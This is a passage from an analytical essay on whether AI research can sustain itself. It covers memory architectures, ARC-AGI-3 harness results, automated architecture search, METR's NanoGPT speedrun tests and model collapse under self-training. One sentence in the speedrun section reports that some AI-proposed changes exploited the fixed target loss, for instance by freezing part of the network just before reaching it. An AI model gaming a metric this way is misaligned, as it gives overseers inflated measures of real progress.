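A model can also keep what it learns outside its weights. It can write notes to a file, and software can load them into the context window at the next session. If the notes grow too long, the software retrieves only the passages that look relevant.

*The next paradigm*, an essay on Patel's website, sets out the argument that if in-context learning becomes good enough over long periods, a model's weights may never need to change on the job.

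*Learning on the Job* (2026) tested whether stored memory could help Mistral Large, a language model, while its weights stayed fixed. The model succeeded in 6.4 per cent of attempts with no memory, 10.3 per cent with a store of past experience, and 17 per cent with a store of instructions. With a store built by Anthropic's Sonnet, it succeeded in 28.9 per cent, so a better store helped a great deal.

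The improvement was less reliable than those averages suggest. With stored instructions, the model kept only 65 per cent of the solutions it had already found, compared with 88 per cent with stored experience. With either kind of memory, it completed 3.1 per cent of tasks four times out of four, the same share as with no memory.

Models can also misuse notes. *When Memories Get Good* describes how Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignored it. According to the post, ordinary training should fix much of this over 2026 and 2027. A deeper worry is that notes can record only what the model can put into words. A researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running may be hard to write down, though nobody has shown that AI research depends on that kind of knowledge.

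### Titans and nested learning

Google's Titans architecture puts a memory inside the model and changes it during use. The memory is a small neural network, and it works roughly like this:

1. The model turns each new piece of text into a key, which is like a label, and a value, which is the content to store.
2. The memory tries to predict the value from the key.
3. The model adjusts the memory's weights to reduce the error, while older content fades a little.
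4. To recall something, the model sends the memory a query and uses what comes back.

In simplified form, the update is:

new memory = α × (old memory) − η × (gradient of the squared error)

Here α sets how much of its old value the memory keeps, and η scales each change. The gradient shows how the error changes as the weights change. Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0 and should return 5 for a key of 1. With α at 1 and η at 0.1, it moves to 1 after one exposure and to 1.8 after a second. A surprising item changes the memory more than an item the memory already predicts well.

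Behrouz and colleagues extend this in an architecture called Hope. In Hope, the parts that produce the keys and values change as the model reads, and so do the settings for how fast it learns and forgets. Hope also replaces the transformer's feedforward layers, which store much of its long-term knowledge, with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon forget, and the slow blocks, which hold lasting knowledge, can restore some of what the fast ones lose.

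At 760 million parameters, Hope averaged 52.3 per cent on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 51.7 for Titans and 50.1 for a transformer. At 1.3 billion parameters, the averages were 58.0, 56.8 and 53.4. Hope's lead over the transformer doubled, which might mean that its advantage grows with scale. But this comparison covers only two sizes, and the larger models also trained on more than three times as much text. By the usual rule of thumb, the larger run used about 8 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/250 of the 2 × 10^23 that Gundlach and colleagues took as the frontier in 2025.

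Both new designs, Hope and Titans, were poor at exact recall. When models had to find one line among several similar ones in a text of 16,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read), the transformer scored 61.4 per cent, Hope 14.8 and Titans 8.2. A version of Hope that kept the transformer's attention mechanism scored 60.8. An AI research assistant that has to find the right number in a long log would need that mechanism.

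The group also converted existing transformers, which is more relevant to whether a new architecture is necessary. They made the feedforward layers updatable in Llama models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. The converted models learned growing sets of text categories better than unconverted Llama models with the same extra training. In another test, models learned two languages with few speakers, Manchu and Kalamang. Ordinary in-context learning lost most of its benefit when the models learned Manchu first and then Kalamang, while Hope with three extra levels of memory kept nearly all of it.

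A converted Llama counts as a new architecture here because it can store and update information that the original can't. But it keeps the original's weights and most of its structure. If continual learning does need a change of architecture, laboratories might be able to make do with a modest change to models they already have.

### Learning from few examples

Because training moves in such small steps, a model needs to see far more text than any person reads. *The next paradigm* puts models' sample efficiency during training, or how much they learn from each example, at about a millionth of a human's. This could matter a lot for AI research, since a laboratory can afford only a few of the largest training runs and learns only a few things from each.

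The essay also gives the standard reply, that developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. The relevant measure is how quickly the model learns within a session, which has been improving. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded attempts at every job, and concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. The objection applies less to AI research, which involves a narrow range of jobs and is recorded in detail on computers.

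Transformers can learn from few examples in a narrow setting. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to six examples of a hidden rule. But the engineers built the puzzles' two-dimensional layout into the model and trained it on altered copies of the examples, so part of its efficiency came from the engineers' work. It solved about 17 per cent of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

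The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need help from symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes a symbolic system they built with no neural network. It scored 13.3 per cent on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Combined with the previous year's best neural system, it scored 31.5 per cent on a contest leaderboard. These results are self-reported, but they make combining symbolic and neural methods look promising. That need not involve a new kind of network, because a transformer can already write and run symbolic programs.

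### Predicting the physical world

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are the wrong starting point because they learn from text rather than from the world it describes. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to build world models, systems that predict what will happen next and what an action would change. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still called language models a dead end at a conference in July 2026. Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* covers a September lecture in which he also argued against training models to predict pixels.

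His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An ordinary generative model is trained to reconstruct a hidden part of a video in full, including details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. In a JEPA, one network turns the visible part into a list of numbers that summarises it, and another does the same for the hidden part. A third network predicts the hidden part's summary from the visible part's, and training reduces the error in that prediction. The summaries can leave out the movement of the leaves and keep what is predictable, such as the path of a ball.

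The system could give every scene the same summary, which would be perfectly predictable but useless, so training has to prevent that. To plan, the system predicts the summary that would follow each possible action and picks the action that brings it closest to the goal.

The evidence so far is thin. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) says that preprints from LeCun's circle in May supported the training target but showed that current models are still brittle. NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model, co-developed by LeCun, that adjusts while planning if the lighting changes or an object weighs less than expected. Neither account compares such a model with a language model on research tasks.

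LeCun may be right about human-level intelligence, and this gap may still not hold back AI research. He acknowledged to Wired that language models are becoming "really good at generating code", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Most AI research consists of writing and running code. Physical prediction matters more for robots, chemistry and chip making. AMI's case has also softened, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde*, which describes world models as a complement to language models.

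### Unfamiliar problems and ARC-AGI-3

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, has long argued that language models depend too heavily on their training data. He said on a podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) by five to ten years, a remark later quoted in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). His organisation, ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

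ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test this. It consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. To score each level, the number of actions a person needed is divided by the number the AI needed, and the result is squared and capped at 100 per cent. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as a person scores 1 per cent.

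The best model scored 0.37 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when the test was released, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, though ARC Prize later revised the score to 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5's score as 0.43 per cent. In April, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent.

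That score came from ARC Prize's standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and decides what it sees of its own past. The standard one carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. ARC Prize also ran Astra with OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both sets of scores:

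| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long, so Sol repeatedly had to work out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

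Astra is the same model in both columns, so the difference can't come from new knowledge in its weights. It could learn these games, but losing track of its own work held it back. Even with reasoning switched off, its score rose from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent. There should have been little private reasoning to preserve, so most of that gain probably came from a better record of the game, though the results don't separate the effects of the two features.

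Good working memory within a game differs from durable memory. Astra's weights didn't change as it played, and the test doesn't measure whether playing forty-nine games makes the fiftieth easier. A research project may run for months and depend on lessons from earlier projects.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, even though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent and Sol's 7.8, which is still a very large improvement.

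A high score may come from answers that people built into the harness. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a harness made for it, and zero on an unfamiliar one. This suspicion is weaker for Astra, because general context management contains no strategy for any particular game. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* claims nearly full marks for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16 officially, but the higher score is the harness maker's own result.

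Astra learned from little experience as well. With OpenAI's context management, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way. In another set-up, where Astra could run code, it wrote small programs that modelled the moving patrols in a maze game and checked its predictions against what happened. These programs were a simple world model, although a deterministic game is much easier to model than a laboratory or a street.

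ARC Prize calls the result a milestone but is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and goals and lack the real world's open-endedness. Even so, after September 2026 it is hard to argue that deployed models cannot handle unfamiliar problems at all. ARC Prize measured what Astra did, not how OpenAI built it, so we can't tell from the scores whether better training or a change of architecture produced the result.

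### Would notes, software and further training be enough?

The ARC results support the view that better software around existing models will fill many of the gaps. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats a new paradigm as one of four routes to systems beyond human level, alongside scaling, large groups of AI agents and recursive improvement, and several of these could happen together. It attributes past gains in efficiency largely to many small changes, whereas Gundlach and colleagues gave most of the credit to the transformer. Whichever account is right, a new architecture could be useful without being the only way forward.

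The case for software has its own weaknesses. Each summary of a long history omits details, and an early one may matter months later. The model also has to use inference compute to reread its notes, which it wouldn't need to do if the knowledge were in its weights. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a playbook of lessons raised a model's success on three-step web tasks from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent, but success fell close to zero on ten-step tasks. If people also have to design new software for every kind of research, the loop still needs their labour, though the tools Astra built suggest that models may take over some of that work.

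The mathematical limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass do not by themselves show that a new architecture is needed, because they don't carry over to a system that can keep notes and run programs. Behrouz and colleagues point out that a transformer does a limited amount of step-by-step computation each time it processes a token, which makes some problems hard to solve in a single pass. But a model can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue the computation over further passes.

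A direct test would give two systems the same compute and the same long series of research projects. One would keep notes and retrain every few months, while the other would update its weights as it worked. If only the second kept improving from project to project, the case for a new architecture would be much stronger. The weight-updating experiments described here used models of at most 8 billion parameters and tasks far shorter than a research project.

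## Can AI systems find better architectures and training methods themselves?

If AI systems can find a new architecture themselves, needing one won't stop AI research from becoming self-sustaining. They have already searched for new architectures and for faster ways to train existing ones. Most of the improvements they found are small changes to designs people invented.

### The search cycle

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a simple example called autoresearch in March 2026. An AI agent works on the code that trains a small language model and repeats these steps:

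1. Propose a change, using the record of earlier experiments.
2. Edit the training code. The agent can change the architecture, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and any of the settings.
3. Train the model for five minutes.
4. Measure how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen.
5. Keep the change if the score improved, and discard it if not.

The agent can't change the data preparation or the scoring code. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* reports a pace of about 12 experiments an hour, with no person judging the results.

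Karpathy ran the agent for two days on code he had already tuned by hand. It ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Fortune (2026) reports that these made a larger model train 11 per cent faster. The time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The gain on the larger model shows that at least some of the changes help beyond the five-minute test.

The changes were modest, though. The agent adjusted constants in the optimiser and added a missing multiplier to a normalisation step. It also changed the random seed, which sets the model's starting numbers, and any gain from that is luck. Karpathy himself called the work "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)", as quoted in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026).

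### From fixed menus to free-form code

Automated architecture search is older than today's language models. In neural architecture search, which became popular in the mid-2010s, engineers define a set of options, such as the type of each layer and how the layers connect, and a program tries combinations of them. The program can find a better combination than people would, but it can't add new options to the set.

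Language models loosen this limit because they can write new code. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) found that their proposals improved a design quickly and then levelled off. Each proposal was close to an independent guess, so the model didn't systematically test how several choices worked together. The results improved further when the model turned its best design into a set of options for a conventional search to explore.

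Google's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses Gemini models to write and revise programs, and builds each new round on the ones that score well. Cunningham and Shetty report that it made an important part of Gemini's training code 23 per cent faster and recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity through better scheduling. These savings are large at Google's scale, but they came from running existing models more efficiently and didn't change how the models work.

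AI systems have also found new training methods. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, includes two examples in its own account of its successes. In 2024, a language model devised DiscoPOP, a method for training models on human preferences. Sakana's ShinkaEvolve system later found a new way to spread work evenly among the parts of a mixture-of-experts model. Both methods change what training rewards, which goes further than adjusting a constant.

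### ASI-Arch

The boldest claim for automated architecture design came in a paper on ASI-Arch, a system that designs, trains and analyses models. The paper was first titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. In the current version, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report 1,773 experiments on linear attention.

A transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Linear attention uses a fixed-size memory instead, so the work only doubles. The group started from DeltaNet, a design whose memory corrects itself when it returns the wrong value, much as the memory in Titans does.

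The first trials used models of 20 million parameters trained on a billion tokens. Of the 1,773 designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the group's other checks. The group retrained about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. It then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens.

The best of the five averaged 52.01 per cent across 14 tests, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, a strong human design. Its improvement over DeltaNet was nearly three times Mamba2's, as the paper claims, but the improvements were only 0.97 and 0.34 points. Gated DeltaNet, which people designed to improve on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points lower than DeltaNet because it did badly on two tests. If two tests can move the average that much, a one-point lead is weak evidence. The best design's drop in perplexity on Wikipedia text, from 17.00 to 15.77,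 is more convincing. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token.

The search also used some of the tests that went into the final average. On those tests, the five designs beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points, but on six new tests their lead was only 0.29. The count of 105 is also less impressive than it sounds, because any number of designs can beat the same baseline without improving on one another. And the final comparison didn't include a standard transformer.

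Xu and colleagues used a language model to classify where the ideas came from. It attributed 51.7 per cent of all the ideas to published human research, and 48.6 per cent of those in the 105 successful designs. The strongest designs combined known techniques in new ways, sending information along several parallel paths and using gates to control how much each path contributed. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) also applies a similar system to training data and training algorithms, but its architecture gain over DeltaNet is again nearly three times Mamba2's.

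### A search by sixteen agents

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) describes a search that made fewer attempts and put far more resources into each. The search used sixteen agents, all running GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had a guide to a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or streaming algorithms. It kept private notes and could read a shared record of all the agents' results.

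The team had 80 attempts. Each approved design became a model of about 150 million parameters, trained on roughly 15 billion tokens, which is about a hundred times the compute of a first-round ASI-Arch trial. To choose who went next, the software gave each agent a score:

score = (average recent gain) + c × √(log(recent attempts by all agents) / (recent attempts by this agent))

The average favours agents whose ideas have worked, and the square root favours agents that have had few chances. The constant c sets the balance between the two. The chosen agent proposed a change, two AI reviewers checked it, and another agent wrote the code.

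The winning design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory to an existing design, Gated DeltaNet-2. The original memory is a table of numbers, and what the model reads from it depends on the current query. The new one is a single list of numbers that contributes the same thing whatever the query. At 1.3 billion parameters, the new design beat the original at predicting text, common-sense reasoning and retrieving information. Each of the larger runs used roughly 8 × 10^20 operations, a tiny fraction of what companies use to train their leading models.

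The agents went beyond tuning by changing how a model stores and retrieves information, but they had to keep the rest of the network, including its depth and width. People had also chosen the problem, the starting design and the scores. When Liu and colleagues removed the guides to different fields, the search levelled off early, so how people organised the team affected what it found.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

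In these searches, AI systems compete mainly with a published baseline. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, allows a comparison with years of human effort. Contributors train a small language model on eight H100 chips until its loss falls to 3.28, and the fastest time wins. They can change the architecture, the optimiser and the code. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they made 82 improvements and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2, a 33-fold speed-up. Four of the records are credited partly to an AI agent.

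METR (2026) estimated how much human work this took. Two leading contributors said six of their records had taken 142 hours and produced a combined gain of 9.8 per cent, or about 14 hours for each one per cent. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record, then multiplied those estimates by 1.58 because they were lower than the contributors' own. It settled on about 16 hours for each one per cent. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

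This price applies only to the later records, from about the nineteenth onwards. Over those records, training time fell by 57 per cent, equivalent to about 84 successive cuts of one per cent (0.99^84 ≈ 0.43). At $2,500 each, those cuts cost $210,000. The earlier records mostly used known techniques and cost about $50,000 altogether, or around $200 for each one per cent. The sum, $260,000, is close to METR's own total of about $250,000 (1,650 hours at $150 an hour).

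The total is a rough estimate. It assumes a junior AI researcher's pay and leaves out chips, which cost the two contributors only a few thousand dollars each. It also leaves out the research behind borrowed ideas and about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about the problem. The multiplier of 1.58 is estimated from only six records. METR's 95 per cent interval, from 1.07 to 2.62, would put the total between about $170,000 and $410,000.

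METR then had six AI models start from the 78th record, when training took 85.56 seconds. Each run could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of experiments on 32 H100 chips. For each model, METR estimated an expenditure horizon, the budget at which AI and human labour produce the same improvement. The AI does better than people below that budget and worse above it.

| Model | Speed-up after METR's checks | Expenditure horizon |
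|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | $0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | None | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 |

The remaining two models, including GPT-5.2, also made real gains, with horizons of at least $600. At METR's price for human labour, the full $10,000 would buy four successive cuts of one per cent, well ahead of the best AI result. Experiments made up most of the cost of the AI runs, and METR thinks its software wasted many of them. But it expects that fixing this would make the same gains cheaper, not much larger.

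The contest's maintainer judged that about 70 per cent of the ideas from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were good enough to merge into the shared code. His favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the model found by studying its own training logs. Opus 4.8 gained most from giving the last stage of training a larger share of the steps. He called most of the rest "fiddling with knobs". Some changes exploited the target loss of 3.28, for instance by freezing part of the network just before reaching it.

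The horizons depend heavily on the cost of human work. If a one per cent gain costs people $10,000, the horizons for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 rise to $9,400 and $14,400, but if it costs $1,000, they fall to $160 and $120. AI agents had also contributed to the starting record, so some of the easy gains had already been made. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* points out that METR didn't test newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra is newer still.

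### Fifty-two times faster

Anthropic's own test seems to show much faster progress. With each model release, the company gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The goal and the measure of success are fixed in advance, and the faster code has to pass the same correctness checks. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4× speed-up.

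Much of the difference between 52 times and 1.5 per cent probably comes from the starting code. Contributors had made NanoGPT training more than thirty times faster before METR's models began, whereas Anthropic's code left a lot of room for improvement. Anthropic warns against reading its result as a speed-up in real training. The comparison between models is more useful, because they were tested on the same task less than a year apart. It shows that AI has become much better at this kind of optimisation, but not how much room for improvement remains in code that experts have already worked on.

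### Low-hanging apples

Cunningham and Shetty explain this pattern by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. An AI agent is like a robot that picks low apples cheaply but can't reach the high ones. People are slower, but they can reach the whole tree. In simplified notation, the share of apples left is:

λ × e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)

Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, and h and a are human and AI effort, each measured as spending multiplied by how quickly that spending yields apples. Increasing a, by any amount, doesn't help gather the apples in the second half of the formula.

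Suppose that agents can reach 40 per cent of the apples and find them four times as fast as people for the same money. The table shows the share of all apples picked when only agents or only people do the work:

| Spending | Agents alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 25% | 22% |
| 2 units | 35% | 39% |
| 3 units | 38% | 53% |

The agents start faster but can never pass 40 per cent. Running the same agent again doesn't help much, because it returns to approaches it has already exhausted. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that, in early 2026, an agent can do as much work on such problems as a professional does in a week to a month before it stalls.

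A better model is a taller robot, so each new model should bring a burst of progress that soon fades. METR's results fit this so far, since GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found nothing and their successors found a little. For the loop to sustain itself, the gains from one model have to extend the reach of the next by enough. The condition is:

(new apples for each unit of extra reach) × (extra reach from each apple) > 1

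If each unit of extra reach exposes 2 apples, and each apple adds 0.6 units to the next robot's reach, each step is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times as large as the one before. If the apples thin out to 1.5 per unit, each step is only 0.9 times as large as the one before.

The model omits some things that matter in real research. It assumes that a human discovery doesn't create new low apples, but a new architecture probably would, because nobody would have tuned it yet. It also leaves out the cost of experiments.

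### Why searches drift towards tuning

Some AI-run searches go beyond tuning. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) studied 10,469 experiments by two AI agents that were building a system to detect collisions in dashcam video. The agents chose from 108,000 possible configurations and found a combination of video features and network type that no person had proposed. After 50 experiments, their best score was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search. Because people had designed all the components, the result shows that agents can combine existing components well but doesn't show that they can invent a new architecture.

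A fixed score that takes little compute to measure makes invention harder. A new architecture often does badly at first because its settings were tuned for the old design, so a rule that discards every change that lowers the score will discard it before anyone can tune it. Changing a constant is much less risky, so an agent rewarded for small improvements will gain more per attempt by trying hundreds of constants. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants in the speedrun, many of them rearrangements of the same few settings.

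Speed limits add to the problem. ASI-Arch stopped any run more than twice as slow as its baseline, and Liu and colleagues required each training step to take less than 1.2 times as long as the baseline's. These limits avoid wasting chips on impractical designs, but they also favour designs close to the old one, because engineers have spent years making existing operations fast and no one has yet done the same for new ones. Short trials also miss improvements that appear only at larger scale.

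The choice of score matters even more if the missing ability is continual learning. These searches scored designs on measures such as training speed, text prediction and retrieval from a passage, and a design could do well on all of them without learning anything from one month to the next. A search for an architecture that learns on the job would have to score that ability, and each trial would take far longer than five minutes.

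### Could small gains be enough?

Self-sustaining AI research might not need an invention on the scale of the transformer. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. An earlier METR analysis of the speedrun (2026) supports this. The first 77 records made training 31 times faster. Simple and moderately difficult ideas account for a factor of about 21, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for deeper ideas.

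Optimisation can also lead to a deeper discovery. A person set the speedrun's third record with Muon, a new optimiser that cut the small model's training time by 21 per cent. Developers have since used Muon in much larger models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, thousands of times more than the speedrun model.

AI agents have not yet produced an advance comparable to Muon in the speedrun. METR rated all four AI-assisted records as shallow or moderate, but it also found them hard to tell apart from a random sample of recent human records. Four records are also too few to establish a limit on what agents can do. An agent could find something like Muon without setting out to, if the idea also helps in small tests, as the transformer did.

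Small gains would still have to keep coming without growth in outside inputs. If an agent gets better mainly because its developer trained it with more compute, its new discoveries come partly from that compute. METR's runs show that newer models find more than older ones, but they don't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs. They also don't show how much a 1.5 per cent saving in training time would improve the next agent.

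## Can a model learn anything new from data it produces itself?

An AI agent that searches for better training code gets a score from each experiment it runs. Developers can instead train a model on text that an earlier model wrote, without running experiments. If this kept working, AI research would not need new experimental data, but a theorem from information theory seems to rule that out.

### The data processing inequality

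Mutual information, written I(X;Y), measures in bits how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Let X be the facts a model should learn, D its training data, and Z the model that results from training on D alone. The data processing inequality then says:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D)

A model can't get more information about a set of facts from its training data than the data contains. If a photograph cuts off the last word on a sign, no processing can recover that word from the photograph alone. An editor might guess it, but only by using what she already knows about signs.

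In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, Li, Sun and Deng (2026) apply the inequality to self-training, where developers train each model only on text written by the previous one. Everything in the new model comes from the previous model and from random choices, which make the text more varied but add no facts about the world. The new model therefore can't know more about the world than the previous one. At best each round preserves the information, and in practice it loses some because samples are finite and training is imperfect.

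Li and colleagues saw this happen to a model that judged whether answers met a user's requirements. The judge inferred the requirements from the conversation, without a fixed list. Each version learned from the previous version's verdicts. The answers stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them each round until it rejected nearly everything.

### What computation adds

Under the theorem, information counts as present even when nobody could extract it. The number 8,633 has exactly two prime factors, 89 and 97, so by this measure anyone who has the number already has the factors. But they still have to compute them, which can be impossible in practice for a number with hundreds of digits.

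*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard theory misdescribes learning. Mathematicians, for example, derive new theorems from axioms without any outside information. To measure what such work produces, the paper defines "epiplexity" as the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. One rough estimate comes from training a network on the data and measuring the area between its loss curve and its final loss.

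Finzi and colleagues use the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell, but a limited observer does better to learn how the larger moving shapes behave, even though those shapes aren't part of the rules. They caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task.

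The code, the data and the random seed together determine the result of a trial run of a small model. By the theorem's measure, the experiment therefore adds almost nothing, but nobody knows the result until a computer has done the training. So the premise that a loop eventually stops making progress if it only reworks what it has is false if "what it has" includes everything computation could reveal. The premise still holds for facts that the starting data don't determine, such as how an untested material behaves.

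### What a verifier adds

A verifier can bring in information that the training data lacked. If S stands for its verdicts, the limit becomes:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;S|D)

The last term is the information the verdicts add beyond the data. It falls to zero if the verdicts merely repeat the model's own judgments. Li and colleagues conclude that whether data is synthetic matters less than whether something stable and independent selects it. A fixed rubric or an unchanging teacher model can provide this selection, but a judge that changes along with its student can't do so for long.

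For proofs and programs, the verifier contributes partly by doing computation. A proof checker's verdict follows from the rules of logic, so an observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from it. A real model can still learn a great deal because its computing power is limited.

### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested the effect of training models on generated text without selecting any of it. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset, had it generate another, and repeated the process.

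Training on the real articles cut the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations trained without any of the original articles performed worse, and the paper reports the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When every round of training included a random tenth of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

The main cause is sampling. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain rare disease, and each generation learns from 1,000 sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the next model has no examples of the disease to learn from and can't produce any for the model after it. Rare things disappear first, and over many generations the output narrows towards a single pattern.

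This experiment became a common argument against synthetic data, but developers usually keep their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, then had each model write a new set of stories. The error rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but it stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data in this test was also synthetic.

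The group explains the difference using linear regression, which is simple enough to solve mathematically. Each generation introduces some error. If new data replaces old data, every generation's error counts in full. If data accumulates, the error from generation i has a weight of at most 1/i², and the total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first generation's error. If the dataset grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output, the weights are 1/i, and their sum grows slowly but without limit.

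| Generations | Replace old data | Replace it with ever larger synthetic sets | Keep everything (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Models may not improve even when their error is limited. In the group's test on images of faces, the error still rose slowly as data accumulated, and the models stopped drawing details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that adding too much synthetic data to real data produces a worse model than training on the real data alone. Improvement seems to require selecting the synthetic data. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), synthetic data improved models after an external verifier picked out the good examples.

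Researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes collapse as highly sensitive to even small amounts of synthetic data. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that fully closed loops degrade but that no practical system has to be fully closed. Nobody has worked out the minimum amount of outside information a system needs to avoid degrading.

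The survey also reports a theoretical claim that models must degenerate if the share of outside information shrinks towards zero. This seems to conflict with the accumulation result, where the error stays bounded even though real data makes up only a hundredth of the total by the hundredth generation. The two results rest on different assumptions about training, and neither describes how a leading company builds a model.

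### The generation-verification gap

A model might also act as its own verifier, if it finds checking an answer easier than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap:

gap = (average score of the answers after selection) − (average score before selection)

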